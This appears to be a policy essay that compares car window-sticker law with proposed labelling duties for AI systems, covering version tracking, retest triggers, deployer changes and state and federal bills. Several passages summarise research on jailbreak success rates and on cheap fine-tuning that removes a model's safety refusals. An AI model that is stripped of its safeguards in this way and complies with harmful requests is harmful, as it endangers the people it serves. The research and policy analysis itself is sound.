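A family label would be the easiest for the public to recognise, since people know names such as GPT and Claude better than version numbers, but it would hide whether a new release was safer than the last. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases from four families by how often attempts to obtain harmful responses succeeded. The success rate rose by 8 percent for GPT models and 10 percent for Claude models, and fell by 7 percent for Pixtral and 5 percent for Qwen. Within the GPT family, attacks that used images as well as text became more successful, while text-only attacks became less so. The family name was still somewhat informative, because Claude models remained the safest overall and Pixtral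 models the riskiest.

A dated version is a much more precise unit to label, and testers can return to it. No changes were detected at OpenAI, which suggests that a company can keep a version stable if it chooses to. The weakness of this unit is that most people never use a model on its own. Kirgis and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface with the endpoints OpenAI provides for studying the chat models. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the endpoint as in the chat interface, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to a different model, and researchers cannot test this routing at scale through an endpoint.

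Those results favour labelling the whole system as configured, and a single setting can matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment in which two small open-weight models were trained on medical advice, with the share that was subtly harmful varied. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 percent. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share rose. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a safety result that omits this setting could describe a system that the customer isn't using. Kaplan's models were small and deliberately trained to give harmful advice, so the size of the effect may not apply to large commercial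 systems.

The drawback is the number of configurations. A system with three reasoning levels, optional web browsing and two filter settings has 12. A law could limit testing to the default configuration and the least protected one that a customer can select.

Labelling each deployment would be the closest equivalent to identifying each car by its identification number. The label for a bank's customer-service assistant, for example, would cover the bank's own instructions as well as the developer's model. But a developer with 10,000 business customers would have to arrange 10,000 sets of tests, most of them for systems with few users. Labelling the configured system is the best compromise, provided that the label also includes the model's dated version. A business that changes the configuration would then be selling something the label doesn't describe, so it should have its own labelling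 duty.

### Which systems need a label

The 1958 Act has no size threshold, so a manufacturer that builds 50 passenger cars a year must label all of them. Laws and bills on AI disclosure, by contrast, rely mainly on size.

California's SB 53, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later retraining. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. A developer can estimate the computing it will need before training begins, so it knows early whether the law applies, but outsiders can't easily check the figure. The threshold suits California's purpose of preventing catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks, because the most heavily trained models are the most likely to have such abilities. It is a poor guide to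 which products ordinary buyers need help with, since a small model inside a popular children's toy would fall far below it.

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill Representative Don Beyer introduced in the U.S. House in March 2026, would keep the computing threshold and add three alternatives to it. The bill would also cover any model that has over 10 million monthly users, has over 10 million monthly downloads, or performs well at tasks posing a significant risk to security, health or consumers.

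The number of users is a better measure of how many people a bad product could harm, but nobody knows it until after release. A system could therefore go unlabeled for its first months, the opposite of the car rule. Download counts are even harder to interpret, because one company might download a model once and serve a million people, while automated software might download another model thousands of times for a single team. Under the risk criterion, a developer may have to run the tests to find out whether the law requires them. A simpler rule for a consumer label would follow the 1958 Act and cover any system sold or offered to the general public, with a lighter version for very small firms.

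Existing proposals differ in how they treat openly released weights. The House bill exempts any "fully open-source model" but doesn't define the term, so a developer that published its weights but kept its training data secret couldn't be sure of the exemption. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to others for use, copying or modification, which would include publishing the weights. Open weights are easier to label than an online service in one respect, because anyone can compute a short digital fingerprint of the published files and confirm that they match the files named on the label. But the developer can't update copies that other people have downloaded, and the fingerprint doesn't cover the filters and instructions that a hosting company adds.

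A company may also use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. A car on the manufacturer's test track needs no sticker, because the duty in the 1958 Act begins with delivery to a dealer. SB 53 similarly ties its public reports to a model's release, but it also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The state may keep these summaries from the public. This division seems right for an AI label too, because a model used only internally has no buyers to inform but could still endanger people outside the company.

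### Cars that change after sale

Cars used to leave the factory in their final form, but manufacturers can now change them over the internet. In 2018 *Consumer Reports* found that Tesla's Model 3 took 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour. Tesla sent out a software update within days, and in a repeat test the car stopped in 133 feet. No one had to replace a window sticker, because the sticker doesn't list braking distance and the owners already had their cars.

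Regulators deal with such changes through other rules. In the United States, a manufacturer that discovers a safety defect in its software must file a recall with NHTSA, even if it can fix the defect by sending an update. Tesla did this in December 2023 for about two million cars with its Autopilot driver-assistance system. United Nations Regulation No. 156, which applies in the European Union and Japan but not in the United States, goes further. A manufacturer must record which software its cars are running and assess, before sending an update, whether it affects any characteristic regulators have approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority.

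The 1958 Act also has no entry for a monthly fee or for a feature that a manufacturer might start charging for later. It requires a suggested price for each option "physically attached" to the car when it reaches the dealer. In 2022, BMW offered heated seats by subscription in several countries, with the heating elements already in the car and software controlling access to them. The window sticker was designed for a product that stayed the same after sale, but cars increasingly change after they are sold. The UN regulation is therefore a better model for deciding when an AI label has expired.

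### When the developer must issue a new label

The 1958 Act allowed manufacturers to relabel a car before sale only if they rerouted, repurchased or reacquired it. This narrow exception makes sense, since a manufacturer free to replace stickers could also change an embarrassing price. Congress never needed to write a rule for cars whose contents changed on the lot.

The American state laws use a broader trigger. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. AGORA's text does not define that phrase. Each large developer must explain in its own published safety framework how it decides that a model has been substantially modified. Smaller frontier developers face the same trigger but do not have to write a framework, so no one is required to define the phrase for them.

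The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words and leave the same choice to the developer. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois adds a partial safeguard by requiring large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could find that a company had broken its own rule on modifications, but would have less basis for objecting that the rule was too lax.

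All three laws also place the duty on the model's developer. Companies that only host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But hosting companies made many of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected, so a reissue rule that binds only developers would not cover those changes.

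A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would excuse a developer from some duties if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" between a model and one it has already evaluated. This would spare companies from repeating tests after trivial changes, but foresight is a weak basis for the decision because a developer could honestly foresee no difference and be wrong. Kaplan describes earlier research in which training a model to write insecure code also made it express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. Other researchers found that training on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals.

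The European Union's AI Act applies a more objective test to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that evaluate students. After a "substantial modification", the provider needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the law's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A company can therefore describe expected changes in advance and have them assessed once. For general-purpose models, the Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date but sets no numerical trigger.

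An expiry date avoids arguments about what counts as substantial. New York uses one for a different document, the statement of ownership and contacts that each large developer must renew every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. Two years would be far too long for test results, given that ChatGPT-5's behaviour reversed in two months. A shorter period would help, but if labels were reissued only when they expired, developers would have to retest systems that hadn't changed, and a system that changed earlier would carry an outdated label until the expiry date.

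The remaining option is to measure the change. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing AI systems safely, defines a simple statistic for this. Run the old and new versions on the same set of requests, record the type of outcome each time, and calculate the share of requests for which the outcome differs:

D = (number of requests with a different outcome) ÷ (total number of requests)

If the two versions treat 30 of 1,000 requests differently, D is 3 percent. A high figure may reflect an improvement, so it is a reason to retest rather than evidence of harm. D also depends on how the tester defines an outcome. If the only outcomes are "answered" and "refused", a system that starts giving worse answers will show no change.

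AI systems can respond differently to the same request, which also complicates the decision. Kaplan reports that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the same version twice, its answers differed 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in another. A law that required a new label whenever D exceeded 5 percent could therefore require one for a system that had not changed. Kaplan proposes a *null test*, in which the tester first compares a version with itself to estimate how much difference to expect from chance. The tester could then reliably detect real shifts of a few percentage points, provided the set of questions is fairly large. If the true share of changed outcomes is 5 percent, a random sample of 100 requests could easily show anything from 1 to 9 percent.

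### Six updates in one year

Suppose a large frontier developer sells schools an assistant that grades essays, and issues its label on January 2. It updates the assistant six times that year. After each update, a tester has it grade the same 1,000 essays and counts how many grades change, after allowing for chance. The law requires a new label when more than 50 grades (5 percent) have changed. These figures are invented.

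| Update | Grades changed since the previous version | Grades changed since the labelled version |
|---|---|---|
| February: new standing instructions | 20 | 20 |
| March: compressed model, to cut costs | 15 | 30 |
| May: filter that refers some essays to a teacher | 30 | 55 |
| July 20: model retrained under the same name | 70 | 70 |
| September: short essays sent to a smaller model | 40 | 40 |
| November: new model, sold as version 2 | 120 | 130 |

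The last column starts again from zero after each new label. In May, the tester compares the assistant with the January version and finds 55 changed grades, so the developer issues a new label. July's update is then compared with May's version. The rules produce very different results:

| Rule | New labels during the year |
|---|---|
| 1958 Act's relabelling exception | None, or one in November if version 2 counts as a new product |
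| California, New York and Illinois trigger | November, and July if the developer's own definition covers retraining |
| EU "substantial modification" | Probably July, September and November, but fewer if the developer planned for these changes in its first assessment |
| Expiry after two years | None |
| Expiry after six months | July 2 |
| 5 percent change since the previous version | July and November |
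| 5 percent change since the labelled version | May, July and November |
| Any change | All six |

Under the six-month expiry date, the developer retests the assistant on July 2 but retrains it 18 days later, so schools have an outdated label until January. The state laws probably don't cover the February, May and September updates, because their trigger refers to the model and these updates change other parts of the system.

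The two versions of the 5 percent rule differ only in May, but the difference matters for a label. *RADE* compares consecutive versions, which suits an engineer looking for the effect of the latest update. If a label used the same comparison, a developer could make any number of small changes, each below the threshold, until the assistant was very different from the one on the label. The law should measure change from the version that the label describes.

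Requiring a full retest after every update would discourage developers from making small repairs, including safety repairs. A less burdensome rule would have the developer update the version number and a dated list of changes at once, since declaring these takes almost no work, but repeat the tests only when the measured change passed the threshold. The House bill already calls for the version, the release date and an overview of past edits. The label could still expire after six months, in case the fixed set of essays misses a change.

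September's update shows why one overall threshold is still too crude. Only 40 of the 1,000 grades changed, so no new label was due. But the update affected only short essays, and if the set contained 200 of them, one in five of those essays received a different grade. Kaplan had the same problem with his damaged models, because a single score across all his questions would have missed shifts confined to particular kinds of behaviour. The threshold should therefore apply separately to each test result on the label, and to any group of users or tasks that an update specifically affects.

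## Separating the developer's label from the seller's claims

Even a system that its developer never updates can stop matching its label if another company alters it before selling it. The 1958 Act limits this problem for cars by having the manufacturer suggest a price on a label that no one may alter, while leaving the dealer free to charge a different price.

The label lists only the options that were on the car when it reached the dealer. Dealers can add more equipment afterwards, and many list it on a second sticker beside the official one, often with a markup called a market adjustment. Suppose the official total is $40,000. The dealer adds $1,200 for paint protection and a $2,500 market adjustment on its own sticker, then a $500 document fee in the sales contract. The buyer pays $44,200 before tax, while the official label still shows $40,000.

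A buyer today can at least work out that the dealer has added $4,200, which a victim of price packing could not do. But the official label does not show whether the paint protection is optional, and an online advertisement may list only the $40,000.

### Rules for dealers' prices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, tried to regulate dealers directly. It held public meetings on car sales in 2011, then relied for a decade on individual cases and advice to businesses. In 2022 it concluded that deceptive practices had persisted and proposed a rule, which drew more than 27,000 comments. It published the final version, the Combating Auto Retail Scams (CARS) Rule, on January 4, 2024.

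According to the Fifth Circuit's *National Automobile Dealers Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the rule required a dealer who advertised a particular car, or answered a first enquiry about it, to give the true price at which the dealer would sell it. The dealer also had to tell buyers when extras were optional and give the total whenever it quoted a monthly payment. The rule banned 16 kinds of misrepresentation, extras that did not benefit the buyer, and any charge the buyer had not expressly agreed to.

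The dealers' association petitioned the court on the day the FTC published the rule. The same association had supported the 1958 Act, which put the labeling duty on manufacturers. The FTC suspended the rule during the case, so it never took effect, and in January 2025 the court struck it down. Seyfarth's *5th Circuit Vacates FTC New Car Dealer Rule* (2025) gives the vote as 2–1.

The court ruled only on procedure and did not decide whether the rule was justified or worth its cost. The FTC had not published an advance notice before proposing the rule, as its own regulations require for rules of this kind. The agency argued that the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, gave it a separate power over car dealers. The court held that Dodd-Frank had only excused the FTC from a similar requirement in statute, and that the agency's own regulation still applied.

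An AI labelling law that left sellers' duties to the FTC could run into the same trouble if Congress drafted it loosely. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) looks safer because it would order the FTC to write regulations and would treat any violation as a breach of an ordinary trade rule. The Fifth Circuit read similar wording in a 1992 law on telephone services as giving the FTC independent authority.

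After losing the rule, the FTC fell back on the general ban on deceptive practices in the FTC Act. In March 2026 it sent warning letters to 97 dealer groups, saying it aimed to stop dealers from advertising low prices and then adding mandatory fees at the end of the sale. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists six practices in the letters, including advertising discounts that some customers cannot get and leaving out extras that the buyer must purchase. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Warns Auto Dealers About Pricing Practices* (2026) notes that the agency's existing rule on fees covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging, so the FTC was claiming that the Act itself requires dealers to advertise a full price.

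The FTC published more detailed guidance on September 15. *More guidance for dealers from FTC about vehicle pricing & more* (Zulovich, 2026) reports that the advertised price must be one that any consumer can walk in and pay, excluding only government-required charges. When asked how long dealers had to comply, the agency answered that price transparency was "not a new requirement". On November 9 the FTC (2026) announced a settlement with Stream Auto Outlet, a dealership group on Long Island, over claims that its advertised prices deceived consumers. The guidance restores much of what the rule would have required on price. But guidance cannot create a new duty, so the FTC must still show in each contested case that a dealer's conduct was deceptive.

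California instead passed a statute, the Combating Auto Retail Scams Act, which borrows the federal rule's name and took effect on October 1, 2026. KQED's *As of Oct. 1, There Are New Rules for Buying a Car* (2026) reports that it bars sellers from misrepresenting a car's total cost, including any price adjustment by the dealer. The act also restricts charges for add-ons.

A dealer can mislead buyers even with a correct figure from the manufacturer's label. The NewsLINK Group (2026), which publishes a dealer trade magazine, reports that the FTC warned in a webinar against displaying the suggested price more prominently than the actual selling price. An AI seller could similarly mislead buyers by advertising the developer's test score for a product the seller has since altered. A rule against tampering with the label would not prevent either practice.

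### Destination charges and the manufacturer's own interests

Manufacturers also have reasons to make their figures look good. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) in *Gunn v. FCA*, which the law firm Handley Farah & Anderson helped file for two buyers of Ram trucks, alleges that FCA hides profit in its delivery or "destination" charge so that it can advertise a lower suggested price. One buyer, Dustin Stafford, paid $72,220, the total on a sticker that listed $56,990 for the truck, $13,435 for options and $1,795 for delivery.

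The charge on another model, the Ram 1500, rose 59 percent, from $1,195 in 2016 to $1,895 in 2023. Over the same period, the IRS mileage rate, which tracks the cost of running a car, rose 21 percent. The complaint also cites research on why a company would put profit in this charge. In one experiment, people saw a phone priced either at $82.90 with delivery included or at $69.95 plus $12.95 for delivery. Those who saw the split price remembered a lower total, and almost a quarter of them ignored the delivery charge completely.

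FCA did not dispute that it profits from the charge. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California nevertheless dismissed the original complaint in *Gunn v. FCA US, LLC* in August 2023, because the sticker showed the charge just above the total and a reasonable buyer would not be misled. The judge added that Congress could easily have required manufacturers to disclose the actual cost of freight, but had not. He allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, and they did so in September.

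Other courts have rejected the same theory. In *Beeney v. FCA US LLC* (2024), the federal district court in Delaware refused to let another group of buyers amend their complaint, calling the attempt futile. In *BCR Carpentry LLC v. FCA US, LLC* (2025), a 2–1 decision that does not bind later courts, the Third Circuit cited the 2023 *Gunn* dismissal and held that no reasonable consumer would be surprised to find profit in a "charge". Judge Krause dissented, pointing to statements by Chrysler, Honda and several consumer guides that the charge reflected the cost of delivery. She argued that under New Jersey law a practice need only be capable of misleading. She also described the 1958 Act as a minimum standard for disclosure, so a manufacturer that complied with it could still break a stricter state law.

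The courts' reading fits the text of the Act, which requires disclosure of "the amount charged" to the dealer. The dissent is more convincing about what buyers believe. Drafters of an AI label could avoid the dispute by defining what each figure measures, and they should also include a total, the line that helped FCA in court.

Suppose a developer asks its medical assistant 1,000 questions. The assistant answers 800, gets 40 of those wrong and declines the other 200. The developer could print an error rate of 5 percent in large type and mention the refusals elsewhere. Both figures would be true, but the assistant failed to answer 240 questions correctly, or 24 percent. A label that required this total would make it harder for the developer to improve the headline figure by listing some failures separately.

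### What a deployer changes

A dealer's markup doesn't alter the car, but a deployer's changes can affect how an AI system behaves, and each kind of change affects different entries on the label. An instruction to be encouraging may make a homework helper slower to correct a pupil. Adding a web browser exposes the system to false or malicious pages that the developer's tests did not include. Removing a filter lets through requests that the tested system would have blocked. If a bank connects its assistant to last year's fee schedule, the assistant may quote it accurately and still give customers the wrong fees.

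Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through its endpoint than in the chat interface. A label based on the chat product would have overstated how well the model behaved in the product of any business that bought access to the endpoint and added no protections of its own.

A deployer who retrains a model can weaken its safety behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's customisation service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. The model then complied with almost any harmful instruction. Training it on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened its safety behaviour, though by less. The model is long out of date, so the price of the attack is weak evidence about current systems. The finding about harmless data matters more for labelling, because a deployer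 could invalidate the developer's safety results without knowing it.

### Ways to divide the duty

Section 2(d) of H.R. 8094, a U.S. House bill, would divide disclosure duties between the original developer of a covered model and a company that builds another covered model on it, including through an endpoint. The second company would have to link to the developer's disclosure and follow the FTC's disclosure rules for any "significant change, retraining, or adaptation" of its own. This would spare it from repeating the developer's work. However, the link is required only if the original model complies with the rules, and the bill does not specify who must supply the missing information if it doesn't.

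The bill also leaves unclear which deployers it would bind. A covered entity is a business that provides "use of or services from" a foundation model that passes one of the bill's thresholds. Those thresholds apply to the model rather than the business, and the count of monthly users includes the customers of other companies that use the model. Read literally, the definition covers a two-person tutoring company that builds on a popular chatbot. Yet the bill also requires the FTC to publish recommendations for deployers that are not covered, so its drafters evidently expected some to fall outside the definition. Section 2(d) leaves a further gap because it applies to a new model built on an old one, and a company that only adds instructions and tools may not have made a new model.

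Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must give technical documentation to companies that build the model into their own products. A company that sells such a product under its own name counts as that product's provider. If the use is high-risk, such as marking pupils' tests, the company must have the whole product assessed. For most other uses its duties are light, and the two businesses can keep the model's documentation private.

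A company that retrains the model can also become the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Computing is easy to count but is the wrong measure here, because the $0.20 of retraining that Qi and colleagues bought would fall far below the threshold, and giving a model new instructions requires no training.

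Two labels side by side would work more like an existing rule for cars. Under federal safety regulations, a business that substantially alters a finished car before its first sale must leave the manufacturer's safety certification label in place and add its own. The second label names the business, gives the date of the alteration and certifies that the car still meets every safety standard the alteration affected. A business that only fits new mirrors or repaints the car does not have to add a label. This rule is a better precedent for AI deployers than the window sticker because it covers sellers who change the product.

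To compare the three approaches, suppose a tutoring company builds an assistant on a developer's model. The developer found harmful advice in 2 of 100 test conversations. After the company removes a filter and adds its own instructions, the figure rises to 9 of 100. These numbers are invented.

| Approach | What the tutoring company must do | What a customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, if the company is covered | Link to the developer's disclosure and report significant changes | The 2, and possibly the 9, depending on the FTC's regulations |
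| House bill, if it is not covered | Nothing, though the FTC would offer recommendations | Possibly neither figure |
| EU AI Act, helper for homework | Tell pupils that they are dealing with an AI system | Possibly neither figure |
| EU AI Act, helper that marks tests | Have the whole product assessed and give the school instructions for use | How accurately the finished product marks tests |
| Two labels | Keep the developer's label and add one with its own results | Both the 2 and the 9 |

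The two-label approach gives the customer the most useful information if the tutoring company's own label comes first. If the developer's result is more prominent, the company will have the same advantage as a dealer who prints the suggested price in larger type than the real one. The approach also costs the company the most, because someone has to run the 100 conversations again.

### Sellers who overstate what their AI can do

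The FTC already acts against false claims about AI without needing a label. In April 2025 it announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found that the detector was 53 percent accurate on general text, and its model had been trained only to classify academic writing. The settlement barred the company from making such claims without reliable evidence.

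Two months earlier the FTC had finalised an order against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making the claim without evidence.

Both cases depended on whether the seller had evidence for the product it was actually selling. The same principle should apply to a deployer that quotes a developer's results. If it has changed the system in a way that could affect a result, it needs to retest the system before advertising that result. A label would have been particularly useful in the Workado case. If the company had been required to name the kind of text behind its 98 percent claim, a customer who wanted to check blog posts could have seen the mismatch before paying.

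### Where the comparison with dealers fails

The 1958 Act could leave dealers free to set their own prices because a dealer's price does not change the facts on the sticker. Giving deployers equal freedom over instructions, tools and filters would let them change the facts that the developer's label reports. The developer cannot prevent this by testing more thoroughly, since it does not know what thousands of customers will build. It would also be unfair to hold the developer responsible for a hazard that a deployer created by removing a filter.

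Yet many deployers would struggle to test their own products. A car dealer can work out its own price, but a school or a small software company may have nobody who can run a safety evaluation. The developer could offer its tests as a service, so that a deployer could submit its configuration and receive results for its own label. A deployer that changed only the product's name and colours could pass on the developer's label unchanged. One that changed the instructions or tools would retest the entries those changes were likely to affect, as a business that alters cars must do for safety standards. If it could not afford a test, it should have to state that no one had tested the system as sold, as a carmaker must state that a car has no crash rating.

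A deployer's changes can also interact with the developer's. A deployer may write instructions to correct a fault in one version of a model, then find that they cause a new fault when the developer replaces that version. The deployer's label would have to name the model version it tested, and the developer would have to warn deployers before changing it. Car dealers never needed such a warning, because the manufacturer could not replace the engine of a car already on the lot.

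## Choosing the entries: what AI laws and bills already require

The model version is a good entry for a deployer's label because it is short and anyone with the developer's records can check it. Other candidates range from the languages a system supports to the energy its developer used in training, and a label that included all of them would be as long as a system card. A drafter can sort them by asking what evidence would prove each entry wrong.

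### Sorting the candidates

Most candidates belong to one of four groups.

| Group | Examples | Closest entry on the car sticker | How the entry could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version, release date, knowledge cutoff | Model name and identification number (declared) | Clerical error, a lie, or one name for several versions |
| Configuration | Languages, tools, data retention | Factory-fitted options (declared) | Someone changed the setting, or the feature exists but works badly |
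| Measured result | Share of medical questions answered wrongly | Fuel economy (self-tested) | Badly run test, unrealistic questions, or a flattering test setup |
| Judgement | Intended use, known risks | Suggested price (declared) | Too vague to disprove, or silent about a risk nobody looked for |

Identity entries are the easiest to check, but some need a definition. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. Anthropic reported that the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, ran to July 2025, but described the model's knowledge as reliable only up to January 2025. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the difference. Web pages collected in one year include a lot of older material, so a model's knowledge of a subject can stop well before the official cutoff. If a law required a "knowledge cutoff" without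 defining it, one developer could print the later date and another the earlier one.

A configuration entry can be accurate but give the buyer little useful information. In 2023 OpenAI gave GPT-4 the same multiple-choice exam in several languages. The model answered 85.5 percent of the questions correctly in English and 62 percent in Telugu, yet a developer could have listed both languages as supported. Later models have narrowed such gaps, but "supported" still has no agreed meaning.

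Events outside the product can also make a configuration entry false. OpenAI's policy was to erase deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, but from May to September 2025 a court order in a copyright case required the company to keep many of them. A label issued in April with the 30-day figure would have been wrong by June.

A measured result resembles the sticker's fuel economy figure only if the law prescribes how to measure it. It could also resemble the crash-test stars if a public body ran the test.

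Of the entries the 1958 Act requires, only the suggested price is a judgement. It is the manufacturer's opinion of what the car should cost, so the entry is correct if it matches the manufacturer's records, even if every buyer pays something else. A statement of an AI system's intended use is similarly hard to disprove. If a developer writes that its chatbot is for general information only, the entry stays true even if many people ask the chatbot about chest pain. A list of known risks is also hard to disprove, because a developer can honestly leave out a danger it never looked for.

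Drafters can often replace a judgement with something easier to check. "May give inaccurate medical information" could become the number of wrong answers to 1,000 medical questions. "Not intended for children" could become the minimum age for an account and the method the seller uses to verify it. "Supports Spanish" is more useful as a score on a test in Spanish. Intended use is harder to convert, but a label could at least state it as a restriction found in the customer's contract.

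### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues, is the main source of the idea of a standard document for AI models. They proposed that every released model come with a short description of what it is for and how well it works, with nine sections including intended use, training data, measured performance and ethical considerations. They also wanted developers to report results by group, because a good average can hide bad performance for some people. Their sample card for a model that detected smiles in photographs gave separate error rates for men and women and for older and younger people.

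That model had one task, so readers could easily see what counted as an error. A general-purpose chatbot has many uses, and the cards have grown longer because its developer may test it on everything from arithmetic to biological weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, ran to about 120 pages. Senators' comparison of such documents to nutrition labels fits what Mitchell and her colleagues proposed better than what companies now publish.

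The longer cards are valuable to researchers, and a label shouldn't replace them. But as the cards grew, no law specified what they had to contain, so each developer decided what to test and what to leave out.

### What developers disclose without a legal duty

The best measure of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses the sources of its training data. A company earns a point for disclosing a fact even if the fact is unflattering, just as a carmaker would earn one for printing a poor mileage figure.

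In comments on a California policy report, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital-rights group, cited the index's early averages of 37 points in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. Much of that rise may have come from a change in how the researchers collected the information. In 2023 they searched for it themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Each company then disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that it had never made public before. Without that request, the 2024 average might have been close to 41.

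In the third edition, published in December 2025, the average fell to about 40. IBM scored 95, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses. The best-known developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, Amazon at 39, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

The researchers revised the indicators and added companies, so the averages for 2024 and 2025 are not strictly comparable. Scores at individual companies still fell sharply, from 60 to 31 at Meta and from 55 to 18 at the French developer Mistral. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources and how people used their models after release.

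The index is good evidence that voluntary disclosure is uneven and can decline. It is weaker evidence of what buyers need to know, because it gives an indicator about training energy the same weight as one about safety test results.

### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have turned part of this voluntary practice into a duty. The list in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* applies to every developer of a frontier model. Before or at release, the developer must publish:

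- its website;
- a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

New York's list has the same seven items, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine set out in April. The firm describes Illinois's requirements as substantially the same. Almost all of the items are facts the developer declares about identity or configuration, and the only judgement is intended use. None is a test result, so a developer could satisfy the list in a few lines without revealing whether the model works.

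Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Under these laws, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a tendency to give schoolchildren wrong answers falls far below the threshold.

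Each large developer must also publish a safety framework. From 2028, the framework must cover ten topics in Illinois, including the developer's own risk thresholds and security measures. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that even the auditors Illinois requires will check each company against the company's own standards.

Lawmakers deliberately left the standards open. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes an "evidence dilemma". Regulating AI early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, so that later laws can be better informed. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison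 of the three laws, John Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

Politics also favoured this approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies review of legislation up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

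The Carnegie and Bailey arguments are good reasons not to write a particular benchmark into a statute, since it could be useless within a year, but much weaker reasons for leaving the label's entries unspecified. A legislature could require "wrong answers per 1,000 medical questions" and let an agency choose the questions and replace them when they become too easy. Under the state laws, two developers can both comply while assessing the same danger with different tests and thresholds, so a reader can't tell which model is safer.

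### The bills in Congress

H.R. 8094, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer to requiring a label. It would direct the FTC to write rules covering all four groups of entry. Identity entries would give the model's version, release date and knowledge cutoff. Configuration entries would include supported languages and whether the developer keeps the data it collects from users. The rules would also cover foreseen limitations and risks, and the computing used to train and run the model.

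The bill's most important clause concerns performance "on public or industry standard benchmarks". The results would have to cover how the model handles riskier questions, including any it answers on 12 listed subjects, such as medicine, weapons, elections, hiring, and children and older people. No state law has a requirement this broad. But the bill doesn't name the benchmarks. Suppose one developer reports that its model scored 92 percent on a medical licensing exam, and another reports that its model scored 60 percent on a test of advice to simulated patients. The second test is harder and more realistic, but a hospital comparing the two scores would probably choose the first model.

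The FTC could fix this by specifying the tests in its regulations. It would have a year to write the regulations, in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and would have to review them annually. But the bill doesn't require it to choose the same test for every developer. A developer could also run the tests itself or rely on an audit.

The bill's rules on format are better. Each developer would publish its information on its own website in a "human-readable and consumer-friendly format". It would also supply substantially similar information in a machine-readable format for a central FTC website, where software could collect the entries for every model. This would improve on the window sticker, which only someone looking at the car can read.

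One clause could undo much of that improvement. It requires the FTC to let developers comply with "some or all" of the law by publishing the information inside a larger document, such as a system card. If the FTC applied this option to the consumer format, the required facts could appear deep inside a long technical report. New York has the same weakness. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a system card containing the required items satisfies the state's duty. The option spares developers from writing everything twice, but a short label would take them little extra work.

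Developers could remove details from the published version for security reasons or to comply with another federal law, but they would have to identify and briefly justify each removal. This requirement is a useful counterpart to the "not rated" statement on a car. The bill has no similar requirement for tests that the developer never ran.

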